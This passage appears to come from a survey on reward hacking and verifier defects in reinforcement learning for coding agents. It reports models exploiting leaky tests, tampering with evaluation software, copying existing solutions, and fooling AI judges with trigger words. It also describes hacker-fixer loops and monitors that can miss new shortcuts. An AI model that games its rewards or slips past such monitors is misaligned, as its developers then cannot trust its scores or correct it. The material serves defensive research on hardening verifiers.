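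Using another language model as the judge may not be enough. In an exploratory part of *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiMo-v2.5-Pro wrote short programs and then judged those that had passed the original tests. Their scores show how well they separated correct programs from wrong ones that only the extra tests caught, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models scored 0.62 and 0.64 on their own programs and 0.59 on each other's, so switching judges did not help with the stronger models' errors. On programs by a much smaller model, they scored 0.89 and 0.79. The result comes from only two models and one benchmark and may not generalise, but it suggests that a new author who only reads the same code may overlook the same mistakes.

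Finally, a score stays independent only if it isn't used to select the agent. If a developer tries 20 checkpoints and keeps the one that the second evaluator rates highest, the choice will partly reflect that evaluator's errors. This is a much weaker search than reinforcement learning, but it can still favour an agent that benefits from a gap in the evaluator's checks. A developer can avoid this by using one independent evaluation to choose the checkpoint and reporting the result of another.

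An evaluation can lose its independence over several generations of models, even if no developer trains on it. *The Verification Horizon* argues that no fixed reward function stays effective as coding agents become more capable. A fixed evaluation comes under similar pressure when developers keep the methods that raised the previous generation's score.

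## Finding and repairing defects

Correcting one check affects every later score that depends on it. Adding the missing count to the dinner tests, for example, repairs three tasks. In a training run like that of Pu and colleagues, with 2,880 attempts per task, those tests would grade 8,640 attempts. If the developer has saved the final databases, the repaired tests can also rescore old runs. Someone correcting a dataset, by contrast, usually has to find and relabel each wrong record. A rule can sometimes relabel many records at once, but only if the mistakes follow a pattern and the records contain enough information to identify it.

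A model trained with the defective verifier keeps what it learned after the repair, because the repair changes future rewards and not the weights. Further training can remove the habit only if some runs in a group score higher than others. Suppose nearly all the model's runs exploit the defect and only 2% succeed honestly. After the repair, a group of eight contains a success with probability 1 − 0.98⁸, or 15%. In the other 85% of groups, every run scores 0 and the model learns nothing. Going back to an earlier checkpoint may work better, and rescoring the stored runs shows when the exploit began to spread. Rescoring also helps when developers reuse runs as demonstrations. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which filtering such data by true reward stopped other models from inheriting the hacking.

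### Testing a verifier before training

The cheapest test is to give the verifier runs whose correct score is already known.

| Run | Correct score | What a wrong score reveals | What the test can miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| reference solution | 1 | a broken environment, or tests that reject their own author's solution | tests that accept only this solution |
| empty run | 0 | tests that pass before the agent has done anything | tests that a token effort satisfies |
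| correct run with a part removed, changed or added | 0 | a missing check for that part | faults that nobody thought to plant |
| correct run that takes another route | 1 | tests that are too strict | other valid routes |

In *The Verification Horizon*, Alibaba's Qwen team describes a pipeline that builds coding tasks from past changes to open-source projects. Each task's tests must fail before the project's own fix and pass after it. This check can't show whether the tests match the instruction, so the team added an AI judge that explores the project, runs commands and reads the tests. The judge decides whether the instruction is clear and whether the tests check what the instruction asks for.

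The judge's F1 score on human-labelled tasks, which combines precision and recall, was 0.91 for clarity but only 0.81 for whether the tests matched the instruction. Training on the tasks that passed this filter improved results on two coding benchmarks and made little difference on a third. Faults were much more common in tasks the model never solved, so a pass rate of zero is a reason to inspect a task before calling it hard.

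Fuzzing, which means testing a program on many generated inputs, is a more systematic approach. Jaideep Ray applies it to verifiers in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*. He starts from tasks with known answers and generates outputs with particular faults, such as two contradictory answers or a tool call with a wrong argument. A loose verifier and a strict one then score each output. If the loose verifier passes an output that the strict one rejects, a check may be missing.

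Ray wrote the bugs in the loose verifiers himself. On average they passed 83% of wrong arithmetic answers, 87% of wrong tool calls and 56% of wrong programs, while the strict verifiers passed none. Adding the checks one at a time showed which mattered. The loosest arithmetic verifier accepted the first number it found and passed 100 of 120 wrong answers. Requiring a marked final answer reduced this to 28. A check for contradictory answers then changed nothing, and a tighter numerical comparison removed the remaining 28. For tool calls, checking the argument values helped most, reducing false positives from 374 to 187 out of 500.

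He also tried three existing open-source checkers. One, math-verify, passed 10 of 60 wrong answers. Those ten contained the right number in the text but no properly marked final answer, so whether passing them was an error depends on the format the task requires. A checker based on the algebra library SymPy rejected all 60 wrong answers and accepted all 40 correct ones, although it could read only 76 of the 100 outputs, compared with 90 for math-verify. Its acceptance rate was lower (40% instead of 50%) only because it rejected the ten wrong answers that math-verify passed, though Ray treats the difference as a drawback of strictness. The real risk is that it reads fewer outputs, because it might also fail to read correct answers in other formats. The third checker, jsonschema, rejected all 80 faulty tool calls only because it couldn't read any of them, so this result doesn't show that its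 checks work.

Fuzzing finds only the faults that the generated outputs contain, and it misses any blind spot that both verifiers share. Ray's tasks were synthetic, and he did not train a language model with any of these verifiers.

### Letting models attack and repair verifiers

Language models can also search for undeserved passes. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) told three frontier models to pass 1,968 command-line tasks without solving them. The models could not see the verifiers' code. An AI judge then separated hacks from honest solutions among the passing runs. The researchers manually checked the first 49 tasks with a confirmed hack and found no mistakes. The audit produced 3,632 hacks on 323 tasks, or 16% of the tasks.

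A follow-up by Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, reports 409 hackable tasks out of 1,860, or 22%. This is probably a recount, because the three models and the numbers of passing runs and hacks are the same. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, the count rises from 13 to 47 of 89 tasks. The audit measures what models can do when told to cheat, which may differ from what they do in training.

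To repair the verifiers, Zhong and colleagues used a loop with three roles:

1. A hacker model tries to pass the task without solving it. It can read the verifier's code.
2. A fixer model studies the successful hack and patches the verifier.
3. A solver model attempts the task honestly. If it passes, the patch stays. If it fails, the loop discards the patch and sends the failure report to the fixer.

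The hacker then attacks the patched verifier, and this continues until the hacker fails three times in a row or the budget runs out. Tasks that share scoring code also share patches.

On 77 Terminal-Bench tasks, the small model Gemini 3 Flash filled all three roles, and the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro then attacked the repaired verifiers. Its attack success rate fell from 50% to 39% when it received descriptions of documented exploits, and from 39% to 17% when it had to find its own. However, the share of its honest attempts that passed also fell, from 76% to 65%. In a task that involves debugging a logistic regression, for example, the fixer added a comparison with reference gradients. This check rejects runs that fake convergence, but it also rejects honest runs that add a regularisation term.

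The loop's patches blocked even more honest work on KernelBench, where agents write fast programs for graphics processors. Zhong and colleagues tested the repaired verifier on one task, since all the tasks in this part of the benchmark share the same scoring code. It rejected every attack, but also every honest program, because the patches had blocked a standard function that those programs call. The loop had missed this problem because, to save time, the researchers had replaced the solver with the reference solution, which never calls that function. After they showed the fixer the rejected programs, it relaxed the patches. The verifier then accepted 98% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's honest programs and still rejected every attack.

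Zeng and colleagues added two safeguards. First, the verifier now runs in its own sandbox and receives only specified output files from the agent, so the agent can't tamper with the tests. The coding benchmark *Multi-step SWE* (2026) also runs its verifiers in a separate container, and most of them retest what the agent built in earlier steps. Second, patches now face a stricter check: a reviewer looks for weakened requirements, the verifier must accept all stored honest solutions, and a model must solve the task from scratch. After one patch, the verifier accepted all 11 stored solutions, but the patch withheld a file that a new solution needed. Only the model's new attempt revealed this.

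The relatively weak model GPT-5.6 Luna repaired 102 Terminal-Bench tasks in up to 15 rounds. The table shows how often the stronger Claude Opus 5 then succeeded, in per cent of attempts:

| Verifier | Honest attempts | Attacks without help | Attacks with documented exploits | Attacks with the verifier's code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| original | 93.1 | 69.9 | 95.4 | 99.3 |
| separate sandbox only | 94.4 | 30.1 | 18.3 | 96.1 |
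| sandbox and one repair | 93.8 | 24.5 | 15.4 | 83.3 |
| sandbox and full loop | 91.2 | 12.1 | 5.2 | 63.1 |
| full loop, patches unchecked | 71.2 | 7.5 | 4.9 | 57.5 |
| full loop, no separate sandbox | 91.2 | 33.3 | 82.0 | 92.8 |

The sandbox alone stopped most of the documented exploits, all of which interfere with the tools or scripts that the verifier runs. But an attacker who could read the verifier's code still succeeded in 96% of attempts. A developer who tested only the known exploits would have missed nearly all of the remaining weakness.

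The single repair drew on up to 15 attacks that the researchers had collected in advance. The loop did better because each patch became the target of the next attack, but it cost an estimated $1.45 per task, compared with $0.24 for the single repair. Leaving out the checks on patches made the verifier slightly harder to attack but lowered honest success by 20 points.

After the full loop, between 40% and 81% of attacks with access to the verifier's code still succeeded across three benchmarks and three attacking models. Opus 5 had originally hacked 295 tasks without that access or any hints. After the loop, 201 of these (68%) withstood three new attempts, though an agent may make thousands of attempts at one task during training. The largest drop in honest success was eight points, for Gemini 3.1 Pro on the SETA benchmark.

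The loop can repair only tasks that its own solver can complete, because each patch requires a fresh honest solution. This excludes the hardest tasks, which are often the most useful for training stronger agents. The loop might also never find AppWorld's duplicate payment request, because its hacker tries to pass without doing the task, while the agent in the AppWorld case does the task and then adds a harmful action. Abrich's method of altering correct runs is better suited to finding such side effects.

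Some tasks leave too little evidence for any verifier to judge the result. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a task that asks an agent to securely delete a file inside a sandbox. The verifier can't distinguish secure from ordinary deletion there, so a repair has to change the environment.

### Checking runs during training

A verifier that passed its tests before training may still fail on behaviour that emerges later. A developer can look for such failures by regrading a sample of current runs with a stronger check. If 1% of passing runs are false positives, a random sample of 50 passing runs has about a 40% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 300 has a 95% chance. If 5% are false positives, a sample of 50 has a 92% chance. The developer should also regrade some rejected runs, since false negatives occur only among them.

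The developer also has to repeat the sampling, because error rates can change as the model learns. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a weak AI judge scored medical answers against lists of criteria. During training, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers did not meet rose from 39% to 65%. A stronger judge showed no such trend. Another study used the model's own majority answer as the reference. Reward accuracy fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps, while the average reward kept rising.

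An audit before training can show where to sample most. In Zhang's study of leaky coding tests, repairing the 18 worst of 250 test suites would remove about half of the false positives. The second check can also supply some of the rewards. The perfect verifier did this in the arithmetic experiments, but the models usually kept the trigger. The corrections for known error rates have not yet been tested against such triggers.

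A stronger check of the final result may still miss how the agent reached it. The Qwen team therefore monitors the commands, network access and file edits in each run. After the team made the tests harder to tamper with, runs that tried to alter the evaluation software passed less often than average (41% compared with 60%). Runs that retrieved an existing solution made up only 4% of the total, but 72% of them passed, so the reward still favoured this shortcut.

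During training, the team penalised runs that a monitor flagged for matching a list of suspicious patterns. At intervals, an AI reviewer inspected a sample of recent runs and added new shortcuts to the list. With monitoring, flagged passes fell from 28.6% to 0.6% of all runs, averaged over three versions of SWE-bench, and unflagged passes rose from 40.2% to 60.5%. The ordinary pass rate, which counts both, fell from 68.8% to 61.1%, so a developer who looked only at that score would have preferred the model that cheated more.

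However, the same monitor defined what counted as a clean pass, so if the trained model had learned shortcuts that the monitor doesn't recognise, passes that used them would also count as clean. An independent reviewer would have to examine a sample of the clean passes to rule this out.

Hacks that resemble honest work are hard to detect. Gupta and Joshi describe an AI detector whose F1 score on synthetic coding hacks rose from 0.45 to 0.63 when it could compare ten runs. It scored at most 0.4 on hacks that were wrong in meaning rather than form.

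Another method reduces the advantage of runs that show the internal activity pattern distinguishing shortcuts from honest work. It lowered Phi-4-mini's hacking rate from 99.9% to 24.9% and raised the share of problems the model solved from 1.2% to 12.0%. The method requires access to the model's internals, and the researchers tested it on only one exploit.

### What to report about a verifier

Studies often describe their verifiers too briefly for anyone to reproduce the errors or compare results. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting the following:

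| Subject | Recommended information |
| --- | --- |
| verifier | name, version and settings; share of outputs it can read; whether it judges whole answers or parts; limit on output length; the separate grader used for evaluation |
| verifier errors | false-positive and false-negative rates, or J with its uncertainty, on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training; whether the errors are random or systematic; results of attacks on AI judges; share of invalid responses |
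| training | a trusted reward alongside the training reward; the final checkpoint as well as the best one; success on the first attempt and within several attempts; variation between training runs |
| evaluation | more than one model family; comparison with random rewards and rewards for format alone; benchmarks newer than the model and a test for leaked answers; results by problem and category |
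| rewards without a reference answer | accuracy of the rewards themselves, as well as of the answers the model treats as correct |
| data | checked reference answers; demonstrations filtered by true reward; published verdicts and code |

Measuring the verifier's error rates at both the start and end of training matters most for exploitable defects. For agent tasks, developers should also report how many tasks share a fault, and publish each run's final state as well as its score.

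### Lost solutions and new exploits

A repair can introduce new defects. Gupta and Joshi report that in Rajan's study, 61.9% of the repair tests that language models wrote were defective and rejected even the reference patch. A loop that ran the tests before accepting them did better, repairing 9 of 11 hackable tasks for $3.60.

In training, it may be acceptable for a new test to reject some valid solutions if it closes an exploitable gap, because false negatives mostly delay learning. Rejecting a whole approach is more harmful, since the model then learns to avoid it. In an evaluation, such a test gives an unfairly low score to any agent that tends to use the rejected approach.

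Defences can also fail against exploits they were not designed to stop. Gupta and Joshi describe an AI judge that passed empty or meaningless answers if they contained certain trigger words or symbols. Researchers retrained the judge on triggers they had found, which reduced average false positives per training run from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses that had occurred with the original judge. A new search then found triggers that fooled the retrained versions in 9% to 31% of cases.

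Only seven of the studies in the survey tested a defence against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning, each on a single task or a few models. Zeng and colleagues also leave this test to future work, so it is still unknown how much their repaired verifiers would improve an agent's training.

### Must verifiers improve along with agents?

*The Verification Horizon*, a paper from the Qwen team, argues that no fixed reward stays effective as agents improve, so developers must keep rebuilding the verifier. It starts from the premise that a verifier only approximates what people want, partly because they can't state all their requirements in advance. Training rewards the model for finding places where the approximation fails. A stronger model finds more of them, or passes every check, which leaves no differences in reward to learn from. In an online discussion of the paper,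 a commenter who appears to be one of its authors adds that each exploit is informative because it exposes an unstated requirement.

In experiments by Zeng and colleagues, every patch gave the hacker a new target, and in later rounds it kept finding gaps that earlier rounds had missed. The Qwen team observed a similar problem with web pages. When models were trained on the verdicts of judges that saw only code and screenshots, they wrote longer and longer code to raise their scores. With a judge that also operated the page in a browser, the results were better and the code did not keep getting longer.

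Neither result shows that verifiers must change continuously during training. The browser judge was a better verifier from the start. The Qwen team's monitor did change, but the team compared it only with training without a monitor, and a monitor with a fixed list of patterns might have worked nearly as well.

The argument is also too general. The Qwen team supports it with Rice's theorem, which implies that no program can decide for every possible program whether it behaves as intended. But a verifier for one task doesn't have to handle every possible program. The tests for the dinner task only have to inspect a finite database, and a program can check all 124,416 cases of the access policy that Arunkumar and colleagues used. Where a complete check is possible, a stronger agent gains nothing by looking for gaps. If every run then passes honestly, the developer can keep the verifier but needs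 harder tasks.

Incomplete tests can remain usable for a while. False positives in Zhang's coding experiments did not become more frequent over 800 steps, although the models were small and the tasks short. Zeng and colleagues found that a weaker model's repairs greatly reduced the success of stronger attackers, which suggests that a verifier need not be as capable as the agent it judges.

Frequent updates can also make a verifier worse. On KernelBench, one round corrected an overly strict patch, but the next two rounds reintroduced it by copying it from other tasks. The Qwen team repeatedly revised the instructions for an AI evaluator that chose the best of several programs. The evaluator's choices agreed with the projects' own tests in 57.9% of cases at first and 67.4% after three revisions, but a further revision with more detailed rules reduced agreement to 59.6%. Developers therefore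 need to test each new version of a verifier on stored honest and dishonest runs before using it for rewards.

Using a better judge in training may also make exploitation harder to detect. Gupta and Joshi cite experiments in which models trained with simpler AI judges learned to exploit those judges, and a more trusted judge used for evaluation exposed the exploitation. When the training judges were reasoning models instead, the trained models' outputs fooled the trusted judge too.
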